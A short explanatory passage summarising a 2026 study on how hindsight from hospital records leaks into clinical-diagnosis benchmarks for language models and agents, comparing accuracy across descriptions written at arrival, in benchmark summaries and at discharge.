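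Leaks are harder to find without a simulator, because people often write the record after they know the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao looked for leaks in tests of medical diagnosis in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026). Developers usually build these tests from hospital records, and a simulator supplies the results of any examination the real patient never had. The simulator often receives the diagnosis too, so developers worry that it will give the answer away. When Zhu and colleagues gave five simulators the diagnosis, it changed how much the simulated laboratory results revealed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

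The description of the patient mattered far more. Zhu and colleagues tested four language models on different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions. The models chose the right diagnosis from 50 groups in 25.4% of cases when they read information reconstructed from the patient's arrival, 39.7% when they read the kind of summary that benchmarks use, and 45.3% when they read the history from the discharge notes, which doctors write at the end of the stay. Deleting diagnosis names from every version barely changed the gaps. The texts still contained revealing details such as "melena" (dark, bloody stools), which points to bleeding in the gut.

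Some of these details may have been available from the start. The hospital database doesn't record what the patient told the doctor on arrival, and a doctor could have learned about the bleeding by asking. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They also tested six agents that could request examinations. The benchmark summaries raised the agents' scores but barely changed their ranking. A benchmark with this flaw may still show which agent is better, even if it overstates how often they would make the right diagnosis at the bedside.
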